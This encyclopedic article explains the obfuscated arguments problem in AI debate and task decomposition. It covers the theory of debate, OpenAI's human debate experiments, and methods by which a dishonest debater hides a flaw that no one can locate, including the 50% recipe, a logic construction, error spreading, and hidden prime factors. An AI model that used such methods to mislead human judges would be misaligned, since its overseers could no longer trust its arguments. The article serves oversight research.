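# The obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate and task decomposition

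## Debate, decomposition and the checking of large arguments

The obfuscated arguments problem is a weakness in some proposals for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who train them. These proposals break a large argument into pieces small enough for a person to check individually. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through many steps, nearly all of them sound, and neither the AI that built it nor a rival AI attacking it can find the faulty step, even if both know that the conclusion is false. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the problem in 2020, after experiments in which people stood in for the AI systems. It mainly affects two methods, AI safety via debate and iterated amplification, both introduced in 2018.

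### The supervision problem

Training an AI system requires some way to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where this training signal comes from. In the game of Go, a program can count the score. No such program exists for labelling photographs, but a person can supply the labels. They call tasks like designing a transit system, setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network "beyond human scale" because a single person can neither do them nor take in enough of the situation to grade someone else's attempt. One could build the transit system and see how it is doing in ten years, but that feedback would come too slowly to train a model.

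Developers often use a proxy instead, something they can measure now that usually goes along with what they want. User satisfaction is a decent proxy for benefit to society until a system optimises hard for it. Then manipulating users into giving high ratings may work better than helping them.

Long documents raise a more ordinary version of the same difficulty. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider a model that drafts laws or contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions. Every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can settle whether it is. Paying experts to read an entire contract closely for one training label is infeasible. The judge therefore has to reward the right answer without being able to work it out, and often without reading most of the relevant material.

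### Debate as a game

Some tasks are too hard for most people to do but easy for them to check. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. When checking is also too hard, a second AI system could help the human by pointing out flaws in the first system's work. Those criticisms may themselves have flaws that the human can't see, so the first system should be able to reply, and so on. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extends this exchange into an open-ended argument between two AIs in front of a human judge.

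In a debate, two agents, which can be copies of one model, see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each agent trains to win as often as it can by playing against the other, much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess program, learned by playing against itself. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

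The rules don't require either agent to lie. Both may give the same answer, and neither is rewarded for fooling the judge as such. Debate relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and training should push them towards it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether the assumption holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. In their small experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else of the image. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels shown, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

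A short debate is meant to help a judge decide a question whose full argument may be far too large for anyone to read. That argument can be laid out as a tree, with the main claim at the root, supporting subclaims branching below it, and leaves that are simple enough for the judge to check directly. A debate follows a single path from the root to one leaf, with the agents choosing the branch at each step. Researchers call this recursive debate. The analogy in the 2018 paper is again Go. The best opening move depends on the whole tree of possible games, yet an amateur who watches two professionals play one game learns something about which of them is better, without being able to evaluate any single move.

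A code review example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the narrowing. One AI, Alice, submits a large pull request (a batch of proposed changes to a program), and a second AI, Bob, reviews it.

1. Bob claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input.
2. Alice traces the function on that input, step by step, and gets the right value.
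3. Bob picks out one step of the trace, a call to an outside library, and says that the library doesn't behave as Alice claims.
4. Alice cites the library's documentation.
5. Bob replies that the production system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

At this point a human can look up which version is running, which takes a minute. The answer decides the debate, even though the judge has read almost none of the code.

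The narrowing works only because a debater needs to break just one of its opponent's points. Unlike competitive human debaters, who lose marks for leaving arguments unanswered, an agent here may ignore everything except the weakest point. This is fine for a chain of reasoning in which every step has to hold, but less clearly so for an argument built from many weak pieces of evidence, where one bad piece changes little. For such arguments, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a point only if its stated confidence is too high.

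In an interview with Filan, host of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, Barnes described one debater as holding a tree in its head while the other searches the tree for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a sound leaf, the judge can trust the whole tree only if the searcher was good at finding flaws. A transcript in which Bob attacks the wrong function is therefore evidence of how well Bob searched, not of whether the code is correct.

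### The same tree by delegation

Iterated amplification explores the same kind of tree without an opponent. A person faced with a hard question, such as which of two transit designs is better, splits it into subquestions about cost, usefulness and risks, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. The model is then trained to predict the team's answers, so that it can do alone what previously took the team. The next round uses copies of the improved model. At first the model can't help, so it learns only the simple answers the human can give unaided. It then learns to answer questions that need one split, then two. If all goes well, the final model approximates a huge team of people who each did one small piece of the work. Unlike a debater, who has an answer to defend, the copy that answers each subquestion works independently and has no stake in the main question.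 Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path in a graph, and the model learned them almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a human, so the experiments don't show whether people can decompose questions that matter.

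### What a weak judge can decide in theory

Debate theorists use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to state precisely what debate achieves. They treat a debate as a kind of proof system that should be complete, meaning that a debater with the right answer can win, and sound, meaning that a debater with the wrong answer cannot.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues put numbers on both. Take a yes-or-no question on which Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. A protocol has completeness $c$ if, whenever the true answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least $c$ no matter what Bob does. It has soundness $s$ if, whenever the true answer is no, an honest Bob holds any Alice to a winning probability of at most $s$. They require $c > \frac{1}{2} > s$. Any fixed gap between the two will do, because one can repeat the debate and take the majority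 verdict. (Later protocols sometimes settle for a weaker soundness, under which a dishonest debater may win now and then but can't profit on average.)

The following classes of problems appear in this literature. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which is the usual theoretical stand-in for "feasible".

- P: yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
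- NP: questions for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof was to find.
- MA: like NP, except that the checker may flip coins and may err with a probability below one third.
- PSPACE: questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.
- NEXP: questions for which every "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

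Each class contains the ones above it. NP and MA matter a good deal for oversight because they cover the case where an AI proposes a plan and an argument for it that people could verify by making many small judgements.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ and look at how its reach grows with the length of the debate. If $H$ answers a question $q$ by itself, the reach is P. If one agent may present a solution $x$ and $H$ checks it, the reach is NP. With two agents, Alice presents $x$, Bob replies with $y$, and Alice deserves to win if

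$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

that is, if she has some opening that survives every reply. Each extra round adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the front of the formula. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question, the formulas cover all of PSPACE. That is the central theorem of the 2018 paper: for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

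The judge needs to check only the leaf at the end of one path because, under perfect play, that leaf has the same truth value as the whole formula. If the formula is true, Alice has a move in each round that keeps the rest true whatever Bob replies, so the final leaf is true. If the formula is false, Bob can answer each of Alice's moves with one that keeps it false, so the final leaf is false.

Counting prime numbers illustrates this. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and the parts have to add up, so at least one of them must also be false. She correctly says there are four primes below 8, but falsely says there are three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice splits it into two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges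 the first group, which contains only one prime. After two more rounds, Alice is committed to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge only has to check that each split adds up and that 9 is divisible by 3. For numbers of $n$ bits there are $2^n$ candidates, but the debate takes only about $n$ halvings.

Barnes and Christiano later showed that cross-examination, in which a saved copy of a debater answers questions about an earlier statement without knowing how the debate continued, extends debate to problems in NEXP. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits of the input and transcript the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If a computation fits into a circuit of about a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough: 20 to identify the gate Bob objects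 to, and three for the values Alice claimed for that gate and its two inputs.

These results fall far short of a guarantee about real systems. The 2018 theorem assumes a judge who never makes mistakes, but people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believed its conclusion. Irving and colleagues leave open whether humans judge well enough for debate to work. They offer the complexity results as analogies and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

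The theorem, though, depends on the debaters having unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false count, which requires knowing the true counts. The best method the 2018 paper cites takes around $2^{n/2}$ steps, which for 200-bit numbers is $2^{100}$, far more than any computer could perform. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the same objection to the original framework in general, since its honest debater may have to simulate exponentially many steps. How much of the result still holds when debaters have limited computing power is a separate question.

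The proof's weak point is its assumption that the honest debater will always pick the subclaim that contains the error. A real debater may be certain that the root claim is false and still have no feasible way to tell which subclaim contains the error. If it picks a sound one, it loses to a dishonest opponent. This began to happen when people at OpenAI tried the game with each other.

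## How human debate experiments exposed the problem

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began running debates in which human experts played the AI systems and a less knowledgeable person played the judge. *Writeup*, the February 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares the situation to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy or wrong answers that look good. If some set of rules rewards human experts for honesty, similar rules might work for training AI systems. If no rules do, training a system with superhuman expertise this way will probably be hard too.

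### Physics puzzles and screened judges

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of the concepts but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that much water, while the air weighs almost nothing.

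The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with one clear answer but no single decisive argument for it. A question about slinkies was a problem because videos showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why. The team didn't expect debate to help a debater whose only argument was that they had seen it happen.

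In each debate, one person had to defend the right answer honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means the rules allowed. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the transcript.

The team first planned to show debate transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and to compare their accuracy with two baselines: their accuracy before reading anything, and their accuracy after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, so the team brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The results were still unreliable. A small statistical edge over a baseline no longer seemed worth measuring. The team wanted honesty to have an advantage that everyone involved could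 feel, so they switched to a faster cycle of running a few debates among themselves, working out how the dishonest side had won, and changing the rules.

Barnes and Christiano later brought back outside judges, as described in *Debate update* (December 2020). They accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected for careful readers who didn't know the subject, roughly the position of a human supervising a more capable AI.

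In August 2020 Barnes also advertised for outsiders to play the dishonest side. They had to know physics well, be "very good at argumentation and deception", and believe a dishonest strategy ought to win. They would face trained honest debaters, and the judges would get five minutes for the final round. If the rules held up in a small pilot, the plan was to recruit more dishonest debaters or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

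### The rules and the tricks behind them

The first debates were free text, and the dishonest debater's best tactic was to avoid the question. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after an iceberg melted if the iceberg's density varied from place to place. The opponent asked what "the density varying" meant and added an unrelated question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters also did well by first splitting the problem up wrongly and then making claims that were individually true. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking that split tended to do worse than one who could build a case.

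The team replaced free text with structured rounds. As Barnes and colleagues describe them, a round goes like this:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made of two to four claims and no longer than 250 characters.
2. Each debater objects to claims in the other's argument, or to the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
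4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate has reached its depth limit, the judge decides the final round, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

As a precaution, the early version let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. The judge could assume that at least one debater never lied, so it could decide against a debater after catching it in a single lie, which is much easier than weighing two whole cases.

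Structure stopped debaters from changing the subject, but it also allowed misleading arguments made entirely of true claims. The honest debater had to pick one claim to examine, and whichever one they picked would turn out to be true. The fix was to add a question to each round, asking which answer is better in light of all the questions and answers given in that round. The honest debater could now choose that question and argue about what the claims show together. For a related reason, the debates switched from whether a claim is true, which can be hard to pin down ("the King of France is bald"), to which of two answers to a question is better.

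Ambiguity was harder to deal with, especially in short texts. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" has two readings. If it means only the volume of ice below the waterline, the displacement does increase, but the water doesn't spill, because water has taken the place of the air. If it also includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could use the first reading when the honest one attacked the increase, and switch to the second when the honest one attacked the spilling. Honest debaters couldn't reliably explain this to a judge in 250 characters.

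Cross-examination was introduced to stop debaters from switching between meanings of an ambiguous word. The opponent can ask a copy of the debater, saved when the debater made the statement, whether "displacement" includes the air, and quote the answer to the judge. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient reading. An honest debater can ask several times. If the answers agree, the honest debater attacks whichever claim is false on that reading. If they vary, the honest debater shows the judge two that contradict each other. Under the February rules, the questioner could ask around ten times and pick which answer to show. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes the judge hardly any time.

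Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to list in advance every claim they would need. This is impossible because the tree of possible follow-up questions is too large. Questioning a saved copy commits the debater in much the same way without a list. The idea came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory.

The experimenters could not copy a human debater, so they used workarounds. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could rewind the debate to the point where the disputed term first came up and continue from there. This works only if neither debater abuses it. In another version, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered in the debater's place, so debaters had to leave clear notes about what they meant.

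Cross-examination also requires the honest debater to predict what the copy will say, because otherwise it won't know which claim to attack. The hope is that two copies of one AI model, sharing their internal state, would each know what the other knows. Two human debaters could only approximate this.

The debates also needed a rule for who chooses the next branch. If the choice goes to a random debater, a dishonest one can keep steering back to the same question, and the debate never reaches a claim the judge can check. Draws are nearly as bad as dishonest wins, since a method that mostly produces draws gives no training signal. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a little of their score to choose the branch. After each round, both debaters say whether they will give up points to continue. If only one will, that debater picks the branch; if both will, one of them is chosen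 at random to pick; if neither will, the debate ends. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and earn them all back on reaching it, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument gives up points without finding a mistake.

Many steps in a physics argument are uncertain, so debaters needed to be able to state probabilities, and this led to a problem with the scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge simply prefers whoever put more weight on what turned out to be the case, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, and training for wins would teach exaggeration. The remedy is a proper scoring rule, a way of awarding points under which a debater expects to do best by stating the probability it really believes. One such rule gives each debater the logarithm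 of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. The honest debater's expected lead is then

$$0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.9999} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.0001} \approx -0.020 + 0.106 = 0.086.$$

It loses a little in most cases and gains a lot in the rare case where the claim is false. So debaters now train to maximize their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

The last change concerns claims that depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true and that together they refute the honest answer. The honest debater has good independent grounds for its answer, so it knows that A and B can't both be true, but not which one is false. If it gives each of them 50%, it appears to allow a 25% chance that both are true. Under the revised rules, debaters answer each question on the assumption that the dishonest debater's earlier answers were correct.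 The honest debater can then give A 50% and, assuming A, give B 0%, which shows that it thinks there is an error without requiring it to say where.

### The tactic that no rule stopped

This already mattered in a debate in the February report, where Barnes played both sides of a question about water squirting out of two pipes. She was sure that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to give one pipe a higher pressure and therefore a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was pretty sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step failed, even though she had put it together herself.

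A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing and sided with the honest debater anyway. But that would have meant comparing the overall strength of two arguments, which recursive debate is meant to avoid. The team called this the long computation problem and listed it among their open concerns.

By December the problem, now called obfuscated arguments, had become the main finding. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

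They published argument trees for three of the questions, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the questions below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at the node. So a tree can fail where the answers below don't imply the answer above, or where a dishonest answer is plainly worse than the honest one.

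One of the trees defends the answer "It speeds up", apparently to the train question. A Physics Forums user, riddle_me_phys, asked what looks like the same question in *Linear speed of car coasting on two tracks*, about a streetcar that coasts without friction round a large circular track and then switches to a smaller one. Its speed doesn't change, because the track pushes it at right angles to its motion and so does no work on it. But it is tempting to compare the streetcar to a spinning skater, who speeds up when she pulls in her arms, and the poster complained of reaching different conclusions depending on how one thinks about it. Another student, 15ongm, reported in *conservation of angular momentum energy question* a teacher's explanation that the track does work on the train during the switch. That is false for a fixed, frictionless track, but it sounds like something a physicist would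 say, and a layperson would find it hard to object.

In the published tree, the answer "It speeds up" rests on two subquestions, both answered "yes", and those answers rest on further subquestions. At every early branch point it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without checking every node. The ball-on-a-string tree has the same problem. A reader of the post pointed out that the honest debater's probabilities there spread the doubt evenly over the parts, just as they would if the debater knew only that the conclusion was false.

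The rules can't help an honest debater in this position. Cross-examination exposes a debater who changes its story, but the dishonest debater has no need to do that here. Payments reward a debater who knows where the flaw is, but here the honest debater pays at every round and most likely ends up at a sound leaf, gaining nothing for what it spent.

Judges could not simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones could also be long and messy. Barnes and Christiano illustrated this by putting two unfinished honest trees beside the dishonest ones. One had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The other, for a question about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. This seems to be the puzzle discussed in the forum thread *Icebergs in Baths*, where one iceberg contains an air bubble, one some unfrozen water and one a railway spike, and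 only the last makes the water level fall when it melts. The honest debater would probably have lost if the debate had ended at one particular node of that tree, and would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

The two debaters' probabilities at the leaves of the honest trees were uncomfortably close. At the largest disagreement, the honest debater gave about 100% and the dishonest one 96%, since the dishonest debater couldn't point to an error and claimed only that each step had a small chance of containing one. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in the step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. Under the logarithmic score, if the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one 96%, the judge has to be about 98.9% sure before the honest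 answer scores better. At 99.99% against 96%, the threshold is 99.3%. A layperson who is 97% sure of a correct statement about buoyancy would therefore side with the dishonest debater.

### How strong the evidence is

The experiments showed that people who knew the physics and wanted to win could write obfuscated arguments about everyday mechanics, without using cryptography or other famously hard computation. These arguments looked much like honest ones. The team had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since they were reporting the failure of their own method.

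Barnes and Christiano write that a dishonest debater can "frequently" create such situations, but neither write-up gives a win rate for the honest or the dishonest side under any version of the rules, so there is no result to compare with the 90% target. When a commenter asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if those experts could find the flaws, the reply was that they had not done so systematically. The people who judged the errors hard to find were thus largely those who had built the arguments or their colleagues. Readers of the December post also reported that they did not have permission to open some of the linked documents.

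In the interview with Filan, Barnes said "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team had done. They had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them". She was pessimistic herself, but said they had not established the result in a way that other people should necessarily believe. Dishonest arguments in mechanics sometimes looked fishy to her, for instance because they avoided the simpler approach of using energy, but in quantum physics she would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

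The choice of questions may also have exaggerated the problem. The team deliberately looked for puzzles with no single decisive argument, so the honest side had to make long arguments combining several lines of reasoning. A dishonest argument is harder to disguise when the right answer has a short proof. On the other hand, human debaters may be worse at obfuscation than trained AI systems would be, in which case the experiments underestimate the problem. In free-text debates, the extra value of an obfuscated argument was less clear, because dishonest debaters had plenty of easier tricks.

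Later human studies measured how well judges did. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment with competitive debaters from New York University. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer. The experiment covered one domain and compared debate only with having no opponent, so it doesn't show how often a flaw that nobody can locate would decide a debate.

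Barnes and Christiano did not claim that the underlying worry was especially new. Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier that debate may fail when the debaters have limited computing power. The new observation was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such cases on purpose, and that these were hard to tell from honest play. This suggested that the dishonest side had a fairly general strategy, rather than one that worked only on a few awkward questions. Barnes told Filan that the team thought they had solved evasion and ambiguity by changing the rules, but that no rule change would solve this class of problem.

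## How to build an argument whose flaw nobody can locate

In the post that reported the failure, Barnes and Christiano also gave a general method for writing obfuscated arguments. The debater makes a series of claims that it is unsure about. One of them is false, but the debater never learns which, so it doesn't need to find a clever place to hide a mistake.

### The 50% recipe

The debater proceeds as follows:

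1. Start with the answer it has to defend, whether that answer is true or false.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim has enough substance that, if it is false and the debater may assume it anyway, the assumption helps to support the answer.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
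5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
6. Do the same again for whichever of these two claims comes under attack.

Suppose both debaters know, from a source the judge can't check, that a company lost money last year, but neither has gone through its invoices. The dishonest debater says that the company made a profit. It claims that the company had made at least $2 million by the end of June, and that if so, the year as a whole was profitable. The claim about June would probably be true if the company had made a profit, but given the loss, it could be true or false. Either it is false, or the company lost the money later and the second claim is false. The honest debater knows this, but it would have to add up six months of invoices to find out which claim is wrong.

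A wrong guess leaves the honest debater worse off than before. If the first half was good and the honest debater attacks the claim about June, the dishonest debater spends the rest of the debate defending a true claim. If the first half was bad and the honest debater attacks the second claim, the debate takes the $2 million as given, which makes it easy to argue that the year was profitable. According to Barnes and Christiano, after many repetitions the dishonest debater either is defending something true or is allowed to assume many relevant false claims.

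The 50% makes the opponent's guess as hard as possible. Let $p$ be the probability that the subclaim is true, given that the answer is false, and suppose that exactly one of the two claims is wrong. An honest debater that knows $p$ and nothing else should attack the implication if $p$ is above one half and the subclaim if it is below. It then picks the false claim with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. If every round is like this, its chance of following the error through $d$ rounds is

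$$\max(p,\,1-p)^d.$$

With $p$ at 50%, the chance of reaching the error after 20 rounds is about 1 in a million. At 60% it is about 1 in 27,000. Even at 90%, when the honest debater has a very good idea of where to look in each round, it reaches the error in only 12% of 20-round debates and 1.5% of 40-round ones. So the dishonest debater doesn't have to judge the odds precisely, because it can make up for badly chosen subclaims with a longer argument.

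### A worked example in logic

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in propositional logic, where one can check every step. In logic, "A implies F", written $A \Rightarrow F$, is false only when A is true and F is false. Otherwise it is true, even if A and F are unrelated.

Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend, and let A be some proposition that neither debater can settle and both consider 50% likely. The dishonest debater asserts:

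- (1) $A$
- (2) $A \Rightarrow F$

If both were true, F would follow. Since F is false, (2) is true exactly when A is false, so one of the two claims is true and the other is false. To defend them, the dishonest debater brings in two more propositions of the same sort, B for the first claim and C for the second:

- (1.1) $B \Rightarrow A$
- (1.2) $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$
- (2.1) $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$
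- (2.2) $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$

Claims (1.1) and (1.2) together imply (1), and claims (2.1) and (2.2) together imply (2), so the logic holds at every level, but exactly one of these four claims is false.

Suppose A is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. But $A \Rightarrow F$ is false, and it is the conclusion of both (2.1) and (2.2). An implication with a false conclusion is true exactly when its premise is false, so (2.1) is true when C is false, and (2.2) is true when (2.1) is false, which happens when C is true. Whether C is true therefore determines which of the two is false. If A is false, $A \Rightarrow F$ is true, so (2.1) and (2.2) are both true, and whether B is true determines which of (1.1) and (1.2) is false in the same way.

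| A | B | C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | (2.1) |
| true | either | false | (2.2) |
| false | true | either | (1.1) |
| false | false | either | (1.2) |

If A, B and C are independent coin flips as far as the debaters know, each row has a probability of one quarter.

The same split works on any claim $X$ with any fresh proposition $P$, and gives the two claims $P \Rightarrow X$ and $(P \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$. If $X$ is true, both are true, and if $X$ is false, exactly one of them is false, depending on $P$. Splitting a false claim this way, and then splitting each resulting claim, therefore produces a tree with exactly one false leaf at any depth. At depth 20, 1,048,575 of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ leaves are true.

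The subclaim under A is $B \Rightarrow A$ rather than B because the recipe requires a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right. $B \Rightarrow A$ is certain to be true if A is true, and has a 50% chance of being true if A is false. If the dishonest debater instead split every claim $X$ into $P$ and $P \Rightarrow X$, the number of false claims would grow, because $P$ is false half the time even when $X$ is true. After a few levels, about a third of the leaves would be false on average, and an honest debater choosing at random would win about a third of its debates.

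The argument takes little work to build. A full tree of depth 20 contains more than a million splits, but a recursive debate visits only one path, so the dishonest debater needs just 20 propositions. The formulas can get long, since $(P \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$ contains $X$ twice. But the rules that Barnes and colleagues were using in early 2020 let debaters define a label for a piece of text and reuse it, so every claim fits on one line.

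The honest debater has to work much harder, because to follow the error it must determine whether A is true, then do the same for B or C, whichever applies, and so on down the path. If it can do this for ten of the 20 propositions on the path and has to guess the rest, it finds the false leaf on average once in 1,024 debates.

This example needs a supply of propositions that both debaters are undecided about. The honest debater's reasons for rejecting F must also tell it nothing about them. The propositions don't have to be famously hard problems. Logically, they could even be unrelated facts, so B could be "it rained in Lisbon on 3 May 1911". But a judge would rightly question the relevance of Lisbon's weather, so an argument in ordinary language needs subclaims about its subject, such as the claims about mechanics in the physics trees. Whether someone can always find enough of these is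 an empirical question.

### Spreading an error over a total

The error can be spread across several steps. In the February 2020 report, Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about how many numbers in a long interval have a certain property. The debaters can count exactly in short blocks, but for anything longer they have a heuristic that is right on average and somewhat off in any given case. They also happen to know that the exact total for the whole interval is $y$.

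The dishonest debater claims that the total is $y + k$. It uses the heuristic to estimate the count in each half, then adds half of the shortfall from $y + k$ to each estimate. On average, each claimed count is now $k/2$ too high. The honest debater can check these counts only with the same heuristic. If the heuristic is too rough to detect an excess of $k/2$, the honest debater has to pick a half at random. The dishonest debater then splits that half in the same way, and the average excess falls to $k/4$.

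Suppose the interval contains 1,024 blocks and the dishonest debater has added 8 to the total. If the heuristic contributes few errors of its own, about eight of the block counts are wrong. Ten random choices lead to a single block, whose count has about an 8 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, or less than 1%. Each choice throws away about half of the remaining errors. Barnes and colleagues conclude that the honest debater will probably find nothing once the number of rounds is much larger than $\log_2$ of the number of errors.

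The heuristic has to be moderately accurate for this to work. If it were much better, the honest debater would notice which half was too high. If it were much worse, the dishonest debater's own estimates would fill the argument with errors, and a random search would find one. The prime-counting debate in the 2018 theorem could naturally fail this way too.

### Hiding a prime factor

Barnes and colleagues also described a more general pattern. Suppose the question is whether any $x$ has a certain property. The honest debater has an argument that such an $x$ must exist, but the argument doesn't produce one. The dishonest debater says there is none, and divides the possibilities into cases. If the honest debater can't find such an $x$, it can't say which case is wrong.

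Prime numbers provide the standard example. A computer can quickly show that a large number is composite (not prime) without finding any of its factors. The basic idea comes from Fermat's little theorem, which says that if $n$ is prime and doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. Dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their account of the problem, is a more reliable refinement of this idea. Finding the factors seems to be much harder, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can efficiently factor the product of two large random primes.

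In Barnes and Christiano's version, the debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, has any prime factors (presumably other than itself). The honest debater presents the result of a primality test and a proof that the test is correct. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the dishonest debater divides the numbers up to the one being tested into $q$ intervals and claims that none contains a factor. When the honest debater challenges an interval, the dishonest one divides it into $q$ smaller intervals and makes the same claim about each.

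The number has two prime factors, so at most two intervals in the first round are wrong. The dishonest debater can do slightly better. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so it only needs to cover the numbers up to there, and then exactly one interval is wrong. For RSA-2048 this still leaves about $2^{1024}$ candidates. With 1,000 intervals in each round, the debate takes about 103 rounds to get down to a single number, which the judge can check by division. An honest debater that guessed its way down would find the factor about once in $10^{308}$ debates. One that could reliably name the bad interval in every round would end the debate holding a factor, so winning this way is as hard as factoring. (In prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, the opponent can instead give each interval a $1/q$ chance of being the bad one.)

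The dishonest debater can't factor the number either. It only has to list intervals, which takes no skill and hardly any computing power, so the construction works between two equally capable debaters. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still credits Barnes with showing that the debate protocols of the time fail for equally capable debaters with limited computing power. The dishonest debater's gain depends on the rules. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), it can force a draw under the classic protocols. The honest debater can't find the flaw in the intervals, and the dishonest one can't find a flaw in the primality test because there isn't one.

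The construction needs a fast way to tell that a number is composite, and the two debaters must have no fast way to factor it. Fast tests for compositeness are proven to exist, but the difficulty of factoring is an unproven assumption that cryptographers have relied on since the 1970s. If the honest debater could factor the number quickly, it could give the judge the factors.

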